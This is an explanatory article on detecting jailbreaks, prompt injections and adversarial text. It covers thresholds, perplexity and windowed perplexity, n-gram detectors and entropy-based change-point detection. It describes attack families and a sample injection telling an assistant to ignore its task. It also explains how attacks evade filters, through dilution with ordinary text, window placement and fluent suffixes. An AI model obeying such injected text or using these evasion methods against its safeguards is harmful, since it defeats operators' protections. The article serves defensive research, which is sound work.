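# Detecting adversarial text: anomaly scores, attack types and false positives

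## Adversarial text and the detector's decision

Adversarial text is text written or altered to make a machine-learning model give an output its operator does not want. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first demonstrations against spam classifiers to 2004. One common response is a detector, a program that runs alongside the model, scores each input and flags any whose score passes a threshold. Its usefulness depends on how many attacks it flags and how much ordinary text it flags by mistake. Both figures change with the threshold and the choice of test texts.

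### Edited reviews and hostile prompts

The older target is the text classifier, a model that sorts text into a few labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on such classifiers. In one example from the paper, a classifier labelled the sentence "the acting is amateurish" negative with 63.7% confidence. An attack program changed one letter, turning "amateurish" into "amateirish", and the label became positive with 82.1% confidence. Most people would take the change for a typing error.

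Other attack programs swap whole words, and some of their successes are doubtful. One replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which made the classifier label the sentence positive but also turned it into praise. When crowd workers rated 5,581 of the altered texts, the original label still fitted 67.6% of them overall, but only about half of those from sentiment data. A fair number of the attacks in a collection like this are therefore arguably sentences with a different meaning, and letting them through is not a serious error for a detector.

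Attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, target the text the model writes. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in text that the model reads during a task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and the page contains a line telling any AI system to ignore its task and write a poem about cheese. The injection works if the assistant writes the poem. The attacker in this case is the author of the page rather than the user.

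An optimised suffix is a string found by automated search that the attacker appends to a request. It often looks like gibberish. A fluent attack reads like ordinary language. Both jailbreaks and prompt injections can take either form.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, which give a fair idea of the range:

| How the attacker makes the prompt | Families |
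|---|---|
| Appends a suffix to the request | SAA, nanoGCG |
| Translates the request into Zulu | Zulu |
| Evolves a jailbreak template automatically | AutoDAN |
| Breaks the request into pieces | DrAttack |
| Copies jailbreaks that circulate among users | IJP |
| Has another language model refine the prompt over several attempts | PAIR, TAP |
| Rewrites the request as persuasion | PAP (three versions, each from a different model) |
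| Draws on the prompts of an existing jailbreak collection | JailJudge |

### From text to numbers

A detector has to turn texts into numbers to compare them, and most of these numbers come from language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelling such as "amateirish" tends to break into several.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing tokens from such distributions. A detector can run the same calculation over existing text and record how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. Perplexity, the oldest score for detecting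 optimised suffixes, combines those probabilities into one number.

The detector's other main input is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a token. The course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe it as a position in a space with many dimensions, where words of similar meaning lie near one another. Each layer of a language model produces new embeddings that take in more of the surrounding context. Two prompts with no words in common can therefore have embeddings that lie close together, so a detector may be able to recognise a request that the attacker has completely reworded.

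### Features, score, threshold, decision

A detector given the sentence containing "amateirish" first computes features, which are measurements of the input. One feature might be the probability of the fragments that make up the odd word. Another might come from the classifier itself. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a detector that deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's output changes. If the positive label depended on a single misspelt word, deleting that word should change the output considerably.

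The second step combines the features into one score. Say the sentence gets 7.1, where higher means more suspicious. That number means nothing yet.

The threshold gives it a meaning, and Tehabsim and colleagues set out the usual way to choose one. The operator first fixes a false-positive budget α, the share of benign inputs that the detector may flag by mistake. The operator then scores a calibration set C of benign texts and takes as the threshold the score that only a share α of them exceed:

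τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C; flag a new input x if s(x) > τ.

If the detector's threshold is set using 200 benign sentences and a false positive limit of 5%, ten of them may score above it, which might put the threshold at 6.4. With a limit of 1%, only two may score above it, and the threshold might rise to 7.8. The detector would then flag a review scoring between 6.4 and 7.8 under the 5% limit but pass it under the 1% limit.

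The operator decides what happens to a flagged input. The system can block it, pass it to a slower and more expensive automatic check, or hold it for a person. Rusert assumes a website where the classifier first rejects posts it labels as unacceptable, the detector examines the rest, and a human moderator reviews whatever the detector flags. Too many false flags would give the moderators more work than they can handle. A chatbot usually has no moderator available, so it must either allow or block the input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, lost trust in the safeguard and extra operating costs as consequences of a wrong block. The paper evaluates how well a detector ranks inputs by risk separately from its decisions to allow or block them, because a detector can rank inputs tolerably well and still block too many legitimate prompts.

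Scores can also differ widely between attacks. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that gives each prompt a probability of being an attack. The average was 0.79 for GCG suffixes, 0.63 for requests encoded in Base64 (a scheme that writes data as letters and digits) and 0.05 for DrAttack prompts. A threshold of 0.5, the natural default for a probability, would let the typical DrAttack prompt through. A threshold of 0.03 caught all the DrAttack prompts and flagged none of 2,000 benign test prompts. However, the highest benign score was 0.027, just below the threshold, and the benign prompts came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of fairly tidy instructions. Messier traffic could easily include benign prompts that score above 0.03.

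### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a detector has processed 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Some papers call it recall or detection rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are attacks. It is 10% in this table and may be far lower in ordinary traffic. When prevalence drops, so does precision, even if the detector stays the same.

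The detector's accuracy, the share of all inputs it gets right, is 93.5%. This is only 3.5 percentage points above the 90% that a detector would reach on the same inputs if it never flagged anything.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. Hockenmaier's lecture slides on language processing give it as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, or TPR. For the table, F1 is 0.71. The formula does not include the 855 benign inputs that passed untouched. *Reflex-Guard* selects its standard threshold by maximising F1, which is a reasonable convention but sets no limit on false alarms.

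All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, and 0.5 is chance. Calculating it requires the individual scores, which the table of counts doesn't include. For example, if three attacks score 9, 7 and 4 and four benign inputs score 6, 3, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one attack and one benign input, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

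A detector with a high AUROC can still have a very low TPR. If every attack in a family scores above 94% of benign inputs but below the top 5%, AUROC is about 0.94, yet a threshold set for a 5% FPR catches none of the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found something close to this with the MTK detector on the chat model Llama-2. For the SAA suffix family, AUROC was 0.942, but the TPR was only 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4%. Most SAA prompts scored just below that threshold, so the detector caught all of them once the FPR reached 7.6%.

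### Learning from benign text or from attacks

Some detectors model only benign text and flag whatever departs from it. They output an anomaly score and need no examples of attacks. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of attacks and benign text. "Adversarial score" refers to the output of either kind.

The difference matters most for an attack that nobody has collected yet. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on a model's internal vectors for 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. With Llama-3 and a 5% budget, it caught an average of 68.3% of attacks across the twelve families, but none of the SAA prompts, a family missing from its training data. A perplexity score that used no attack examples caught every SAA prompt but averaged only 23.3% across the families. An anomaly score can also miss new attacks, because an attack has to look unusual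 on the features the detector measures, and a fluent jailbreak may not.

Many designs fall in between. MTK, from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), computes an anomaly score with an Isolation Forest fitted on benign data alone. This standard anomaly detector splits the data at random and treats points that separate from the rest after few splits as unusual. However, its input features record how a prompt ranks against a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of which are malicious, as Tehabsim and colleagues point out. MTK therefore uses attack examples in its features, even though the Isolation Forest never trains on them.

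### One input is harder than a hundred

Attacks can differ statistically from benign inputs even when a detector can't reliably tell individual texts apart. Suppose benign texts average 10 on some feature and attacks average 11, both with a standard deviation of 2. A text that measures 12 could easily be either. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a threshold that flags 5% of benign texts would sit near 13.3 and catch only about 13% of attacks. The difference is much easier to detect across 100 texts, because the average of 100 benign texts typically strays from 10 by only about 0.2, so a batch that averages 11 stands out.

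Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues ran into this limit early in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which studied handwritten digits, Android apps and medical samples rather than text. Their two-sample test measures the distance between a suspect batch and a batch of legitimate data, then calculates how often a distance that large would arise if both came from the same source. They counted an attack as confidently detected only when all 200 repetitions of the test rejected a common source. Fifty adversarial inputs were enough in most cases. Detection took 10 inputs for one attack that made large changes and 100 for one that altered about 20 pixels of a digit. An attack that changed about one pixel went undetected even with 500 inputs.

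A batch test like this can alert an operator to an attack, but it cannot identify which message to hold back. Simple outlier tests on single inputs did not work well on such high-dimensional data, so Grosse and colleagues added an extra output class to the model and trained it on labelled attacks to put adversarial inputs there. On the digits, this caught over 99% of inputs from a fast attack that perturbs the whole image, and 84% from the attack that alters selected pixels. They conceded in a footnote that newer optimisation-based attacks had broken the approach, though these attacks needed more computation. Detectors such as MTK do score prompts one at a time, but they rely on the internal vectors of a large trained model, and benign and adversarial scores still overlap.

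### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on how much the attacker knew. An attacker with no knowledge sends prompts made without regard to the detector. An attacker with only query access can submit text, observe the response and try again. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the text will help. Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge white-box and partial knowledge grey-box. They use black-box for both an attacker who can send queries and one who knows nothing, so readers can't tell from that label alone how hard a test was.

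An attacker with full access to an open model can compute a suffix without knowing anything about the detector in front of it. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector to get past it, and is much harder to defend against than one who reuses published prompts. Rusert gives the attacker query access to both the classifier and the detector, including their confidence scores, while Tehabsim and colleagues tested only the reuse of published prompts. The SAA prompts that scored just below MTK's threshold on Llama-2 were not designed to do so.

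## Perplexity and surface statistics

The simplest features come from a text's characters and require no language model. They take little compute, are easy to check by eye, and are most useful against attacks that garble or disguise characters. Perplexity uses a language model's predictions, so it can also help detect ordinary words in an unlikely order. In 2023 researchers used perplexity to build the first filters against optimised suffixes, but it has performed much worse in later tests.

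### Features from the characters alone

For attacks on text classifiers, Asthana and colleagues computed many of these features, including the number of characters, digits, punctuation marks and non-ASCII characters (anything outside unaccented Latin letters, digits and common symbols), runs of several spaces, and words that mix capital and small letters. They also computed the mean, variance and quartiles of word length for the whole text and separately for its first quarter, middle half and last quarter. Measuring each section separately helps detect attacks that change only one part of the text. If an attacker appends a suffix of long unbroken strings, the average word length rises sharply in the last quarter and stays the same in the first.

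| Feature | Attacks it can reveal | Attacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Long jailbreak templates | Swaps of single words, injections in long documents |
| Punctuation and digit counts | Suffixes full of stray symbols | Requests rewritten as persuasion |
| Non-ASCII count | Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | Anything in plain English characters |
| Mixed-case words | Random capitals inside words | Misspellings in normal case |
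| Character entropy | Long encoded passages, long repetitions | Short encoded strings, reordered text |
| Character n-grams | Encodings, spaced-out letters, familiar attack phrases | Attacks in new wording |

An experiment in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) began with an injected instruction telling Gemini 2.0 to email out a user's passport number. The testers then removed vowels and changed the case of letters at random, keeping the version that worked best at each step. Over 100 steps, the success rate on a validation set of 500 prompts rose from 4% to 32%. The final version had capitals in the middle of its words, so a count of mixed-case words would set it apart from most email.

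The edited film review is much harder to spot. Changing "amateurish" to "amateirish" leaves the length, punctuation and case unchanged. It creates three new three-letter sequences, "tei", "eir" and "iri", but these also occur in "protein", "their" and "spirit".

Character entropy measures how evenly a text is spread over the characters it uses:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the text's characters that are c. In "banana", "a" makes up 3/6, "n" 2/6 and "b" 1/6, which gives 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46 bits. English prose comes to a little over 4 bits, while Base64, with its 64 symbols, can approach 6. A long encoded passage therefore stands out. A short one may not, because a string of 16 characters can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits even if every character is different. The formula also ignores order, so a sentence and the same sentence written backwards get the same score.

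Character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, keep some of the text's order. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, used them to build a prompt-injection detector. It checks the input for up to 15,000 runs of three to five characters, adds up the weights of those it finds and flags the input if the total is above zero. The weights were learned from 5,000 labelled examples, so the total isn't an anomaly score.

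Encoded and disguised text contains telltale character sequences. Base64 text often contains "eyJ" or ends in "==", other encodings leave strings such as "%20", and a word with spaces between its letters produces sequences that normal prose lacks. In Corll's early experiments, word n-grams caught role-play jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions, but missed adversarial suffixes, disguised text and injections hidden in other data, which character n-grams caught.

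On 524 held-out prompts, Corll's detector flagged 238 of 248 attacks (96.0%) and 31 of 276 benign prompts (11.2%), taking less than a millisecond for each. Prompt Guard 2, a small language-model classifier from Meta, caught 44.4% of the attacks and flagged 14 benign prompts (5.1%). Corll ran both at their default thresholds, so part of the gap in detection comes from the higher false positive rate of Corll's detector. That rate is too high for blocking prompts outright, and Corll proposes the detector only as the first of several layers. It flagged 51.9% of benign security documents that quote or discuss attacks. Corll acknowledges that detecting attacks that keep their meaning but avoid the familiar character runs remains an open problem for this kind of model.

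*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found that a lexical model, which uses only a prompt's wording, stayed competitive with much larger neural detectors on a benchmark that pairs injections with similar benign prompts. The paper criticizes length statistics and keyword flags because they don't directly measure what an injection does, such as overriding earlier instructions or giving the model a new role.

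### Calculating perplexity by hand

To calculate perplexity, it is convenient to express each token's probability p as a number of bits, −log₂ p. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)],

where x₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before token i. The natural logarithm and the exponential can be replaced by log₂ and a power of two without changing the result, so perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token.

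If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A fourth token with a probability of 1/1,024, perhaps a fragment of a misspelt word, adds 10 bits. This raises the total to 16 bits, the average to 4 and the perplexity to 16.

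Unlike character entropy, perplexity depends on order. A sentence written backwards contains the same characters, but a language model would assign most of its tokens a very low probability. Many optimised suffixes also have high perplexity. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the search method behind the best-known ones, repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix to make a forbidden answer more likely. The basic method does not reward readable text, so the result is usually a string of improbable tokens.

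### Dilution and windows

An average over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. For example, a request of 100 tokens at 2 bits each, followed by a suffix of 10 tokens at 10 bits each, totals 300 bits over 110 tokens. That is about 2.73 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 6.6, compared with 4 without the suffix. With the same suffix, the perplexity would be 64 if the request had only 10 tokens and about 4.2 if it had 1,000. An attacker can therefore lower the score by adding ordinary text.

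Windowed perplexity deals with this by scoring short stretches separately. The detector cuts the text into consecutive windows of w tokens, averages the bits in each and takes the highest average as the score:

s_w(x) = max over windows W of (1/w) Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎), summed over the tokens i in W.

A 10-token window that coincides with the suffix averages 10 bits, which is a perplexity of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

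Window size matters because benign text also contains surprising tokens. The table compares the prompt above with a benign 110-token prompt in which a rare surname has a surprisal of 12 bits and every other token has a surprisal of 2 bits. For the prompt above, the 20-token window is assumed to contain the suffix and 10 ordinary tokens.

| Text scored together | Prompt with suffix | Benign prompt with a rare name |
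|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 20-token window | 64 | 5.7 |
| 10-token window | 1,024 | 8 |
| 5-token window | 1,024 | 16 |
| Single token | 1,024 | 4,096 |

A window much longer than the suffix dilutes the suffix's score again. With a window of one token, the benign prompt scores higher than the attack, because the surname's score isn't averaged with those of other tokens. The best window size therefore depends on the length of the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

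The score also depends on where the suffix falls relative to the windows. If the 10-token suffix were split evenly between two 10-token windows, with ordinary text on either side, each window would average 6 bits and the score would drop from 1,024 to 64. This is likely to happen with injections in the middle of a document. Overlapping windows would fix it but require more computation. Long documents are also a problem at any window size, because each extra window is another chance for benign text to produce a high maximum.

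### Adding length to perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used two features: the perplexity of the whole prompt and its length in tokens. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG, starting from 67 harmful requests, and collected 79 jailbreaks written by people. They also took about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, questions about short passages and requests for Python code. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from a single collection of training instructions.

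Nearly 90% of the generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some prompts still had the search's starting suffix, 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces, and scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas found that these didn't work as attacks and excluded them. All the remaining GCG prompts scored above 200.

Benign prompts sometimes scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, particularly ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. In such short prompts, one or two improbable tokens dominate the average. Some one-word messages, such as "yes", "ok" and "continue", had no perplexity because the calculation needs at least one earlier token to predict from.

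Length separates many of these cases. A GCG prompt contains a full request plus a suffix, so it can't be very short, but many of the benign prompts with huge perplexities were short. Alon and Kamfonas trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, on perplexity and length. The trees can learn a rule such as "flag high perplexity only if the prompt is also long", which a single perplexity threshold can't implement.

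They tuned and judged the classifier by F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching attacks: F2 = 5PR/(4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The results on the test set were as follows.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

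The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Its F2 score implies that it flagged fewer than 20 of roughly 26,000 benign test prompts. This false positive rate is very low, but it was measured on prompts from the same seven collections used in training. Alon and Kamfonas wanted more data from real interactions. They also do not mention putting all the suffixes generated for one request in the same data split, so the test attacks may have closely resembled the training attacks.

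### A filter without training

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simpler design with no trained classifier. They computed each prompt's perplexity with one of five chat models of about 7 billion parameters and compared it with a fixed threshold. A second version computed perplexity over windows of 10 tokens.

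Their thresholds came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. The plain filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench prompt, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any window in the collection. Neither filter could therefore flag an unmodified AdvBench request. When the researchers appended 20-token GCG suffixes, at most 1% of the prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one.

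Ordinary instructions were a problem. Jain and colleagues ran the filters on unaltered prompts from AlpacaEval, all of which should have passed. Subtracting their pass rates from 100% gives these false positive rates:

| Model computing the perplexity | Plain filter | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
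| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one in ten benign queries. They suggested passing high-perplexity prompts to another defence, or using the scores to help identify malicious users. AlpacaEval is also an easy test for a perplexity filter, since its prompts are mostly clear requests, with few fragments like those Alon and Kamfonas found in real conversations.

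Jain and colleagues also varied the lengths of the suffix and the window, using suffixes optimised partly for low perplexity, which makes them harder to catch. A 10-token window worked best on average across the suffix lengths, but it still let through 27% of the 5-token suffixes, 32% of the 10-token ones and 17% of the 20-token ones. The shortest suffixes share their window with ordinary tokens, as in the dilution example, but that can't explain why the 10-token ones passed most often.

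### Later tests of perplexity

Perplexity looked so good in 2023 because the suffixes it was tested on were easy to detect. Newer search methods often produce more natural text. One of them, BEAST, builds its suffix token by token while keeping several candidates. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how BEAST changed the perplexity of 21 inputs under the model Qwen2.5. The average perplexity rose in nine inputs and the maximum in only two. Perplexity already varied so much between the inputs that, according to the paper, any single threshold would produce many errors. With only 21 inputs the counts are rough, but perplexity isn't much use for detecting an attack that often doesn't raise it.

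Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, ran a larger test with 1,012 attacks from five suffix methods, including GCG and BEAST, and 1,012 benign prompts. They chose the benign prompts to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity was therefore bound to do badly, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. The more informative result is for windowed perplexity, which could still pick up bursts of improbable tokens inside a prompt:

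| Scoring model | Best window (tokens) | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, so several of these scores are only modest improvements over that baseline. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose each model's window using its held-out results, which tends to overstate performance slightly.

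The preferred window size is only a rough guide. On Llama-2-7B, windows of 1, 5, 10 and 15 tokens all had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.74, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across repeated splits of the data. Single tokens had a clearer advantage on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.83 against 0.78 for the next best size. Windows of 20 tokens did worst on all six models, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute to dilution by the surrounding benign text.

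A perplexity filter was even less effective against prompt injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports attacks on Gemini 2.0 by three automated methods, none of which took the filter into account. With the filter in place, the attacks still succeeded 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time. A classifier that examined the user's instruction reduced all three success rates to below 1%. In earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5, every defence, including the perplexity filter, was at least partly effective, and the report warns that results for the two versions often disagree. A filter that worked with one model may need to be tested again with its successor.

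### The scoring model, the language and the tokeniser

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the plain filter flagged four times as many AlpacaEval prompts with Vicuna as with Falcon-Instruct, using the same prompts and the same rule for setting the threshold. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects to perplexities from large language models partly because they can't be compared across models. It proposes n-gram perplexity instead, which is based on counts of how often short token sequences occur, so everyone who uses the same counts and tokeniser gets the same score. However, an n-gram model uses only a few tokens of context, so it can't detect whether a sentence follows from the one before.

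The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, affects the score even when two models assign a text the same probability. Suppose that probability corresponds to 60 bits. If the first model's tokeniser splits the text into 10 tokens, the average is 6 bits per token and the perplexity is 64. If the second's splits it into 20, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. A threshold of 50 would flag the text under the first model and pass it under the second. A window of 10 tokens may also cover a whole sentence with the first tokeniser but only half of it with the second.

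A tokeniser built mainly on English text usually breaks words from less common languages into many pieces. The later pieces of a word may be easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers perplexity, but a model trained on little text in that language may assign every piece a low probability. The net effect has to be measured for each model. A model trained on very little Zulu will probably assign high perplexity to jailbreaks translated into Zulu, but also to harmless requests in Zulu, such as one for a recipe.

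Alon and Kamfonas scored each message on its own, and they noted that one-word replies make little sense without the rest of the conversation. For example, "Continue" is a likely message after half an essay. A detector that used the earlier turns to predict this message would give it a much higher probability, and would also have context for predicting the first token. However, the score would then depend on text that an attacker may have written in an earlier turn.

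### Improbable text and malicious text

High perplexity is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attacks produce it more often than benign text does. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the plain perplexity filter flagged practically all the GCG suffixes and, on average, 6.3% of the benign AlpacaEval prompts, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The human-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas collected had perplexities similar to those of regular text, so a high score was almost no evidence that a prompt was one of them.

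At the AdvBench threshold, the filter passes every request in that collection, even though all of them are harmful, because a plainly worded request for something dangerous is still ordinary English. Perplexity can help only when the attacker has added improbable text. Refusing a plainly worded request depends on the model's own training or on a classifier that judges meaning.

Many kinds of harmless text are also improbable, including passwords, serial numbers, chemical names and pasted error messages. A block of Base64 may encode a small image or a disguised request, and its perplexity may be much the same in both cases. The detector would have to decode the block and examine the contents to tell them apart.

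## Changes in token entropy within a prompt

A detector can keep a running total along the prompt and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which avoids having to choose a window length for averaging. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector called CPD (change-point detection) Online that works this way. It scores the prompt and also estimates where the suffix starts.

### Next-token entropy

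CPD works with next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token before that token appears. At position t,

H_t = −Σ p(v | x₍<t₎) log p(v | x₍<t₎), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

If the model assigns four tokens a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits, and whichever token comes next has a surprisal of 2 bits. If one token instead has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, but if one of the unlikely tokens appears, its surprisal is 6.6 bits. A typing error in a predictable phrase therefore raises perplexity, while the entropy at that position stays low.

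Surprisal depends on which token the writer chose, while entropy depends on the model's probabilities for all the possible tokens. The argument for using entropy to detect fluent attacks is that an attacker who wants readable text has to choose tokens to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability, and there are more of these where entropy is high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that requests without an optimised suffix, including harmful ones, had entropy similar to that of the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions that precede the user's message). Optimised suffixes often raised entropy above that level and kept it there for many tokens.

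### The running sum

The detector first computes the entropy at every token of the system prompt and takes two statistics from these values:

μ₀ = median of the system-prompt entropies
σ₀ = 1.4826 × median of |H − μ₀| over the same tokens

The second is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. If a very short system prompt had entropies of 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the median would be 2.0 and σ₀ about 0.89. The mean would be 2.5 and the ordinary standard deviation 2.0, because the single value of 6.0 inflates both.

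Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised value, Z_t = (H_t − μ₀)/σ₀. With the baseline above, a token with an entropy of 2.9 has a Z of about 1. The detector adds these values up as it goes, but never lets the total fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), starting from W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm at the first token where W reaches the threshold h. It estimates that the suffix starts at the token after the last one where W was zero. The highest W in each prompt is the score used to rank prompts and calculate AUROC.

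The table applies this with k = 0 and h = 3 to two invented prompts, one with a sustained rise in entropy and one with a single spike.

| Token | Z, sustained rise | W | Z, single spike | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the first prompt, W passes 3 at token 6, which triggers the alarm. W was last zero at token 2, so the estimated start is token 3. The spike in the second prompt is more than twice as high as any value in the first, but the low values after it bring W back to zero and there is no alarm.

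A single spike of 3 or more would have set off this toy detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a much higher threshold, h = 43.9, for their example traces. A suffix with an average Z of 2 would need 22 tokens to raise W from zero to that threshold, so a short suffix, or one that raises entropy only slightly, can end before it triggers the alarm. On their benchmark, W rose abruptly in GCG suffixes and gradually in fluent ones.

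The detector subtracts the constant k, called the slack, at every token. With k = 0.5, W in the first prompt would reach only 1.7. With k = −0.5, the alarm would come at token 4, but W would never return to zero, and the estimated start would be token 1. A negative slack makes the detector more sensitive but somewhat less accurate at locating the suffix.

This recursion is a version of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. In lecture slides, Veeravalli (2026) contrasts it with the older Shewhart test, which uses only the latest observation. Windowed perplexity with a one-token window is a Shewhart-type test. Page's test adds up log-likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each observation would be after the change with how probable it would be before. These ratios are negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the sum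 keeps returning to zero until the change occurs.

CPD uses standardised entropies in place of those ratios. If benign values of Z average zero and k is also zero, W has no downward drift and behaves like a random walk with a floor. For independent values with a standard deviation of 1, the highest W in a benign text of about 1,200 tokens would average 44, roughly the threshold above. Real entropies are not independent and may well average less than zero on benign prompts, but the calculation is a reason to test CPD on long documents before using it on them.

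### Results with perplexity held equal

In the perplexity-matched benchmark from the previous section, each of the 1,012 attacks is a harmful request followed by a suffix. The suffixes come from five methods:

| Method | Attacks | How it makes the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 200 | Replaces tokens one at a time to make a forbidden answer more likely |
| AutoDAN | 200 | Writes from left to right, rewarding both readability and a harmful answer |
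| AdvPrompter | 312 | Trains a smaller language model to write suffixes |
| BEAST | 100 | Extends several candidate suffixes in parallel |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 200 | Recombines the best candidates with a genetic algorithm |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues drew half of the 1,012 benign prompts from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. They sorted the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks into 70 bins and sampled benign prompts in the same proportions. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity distinguished attacks from benign prompts at roughly chance level, so that result doesn't show how well it works on ordinary traffic.

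On LLaMA-2-7B, CPD reached an F1 of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for the best window. The next table gives the F1 for all six models, with the standard deviation across five data splits for the main setting, k = 0.

| Model | Best window | CPD, k = −0.5 | CPD, k = 0 | CPD, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.78 |
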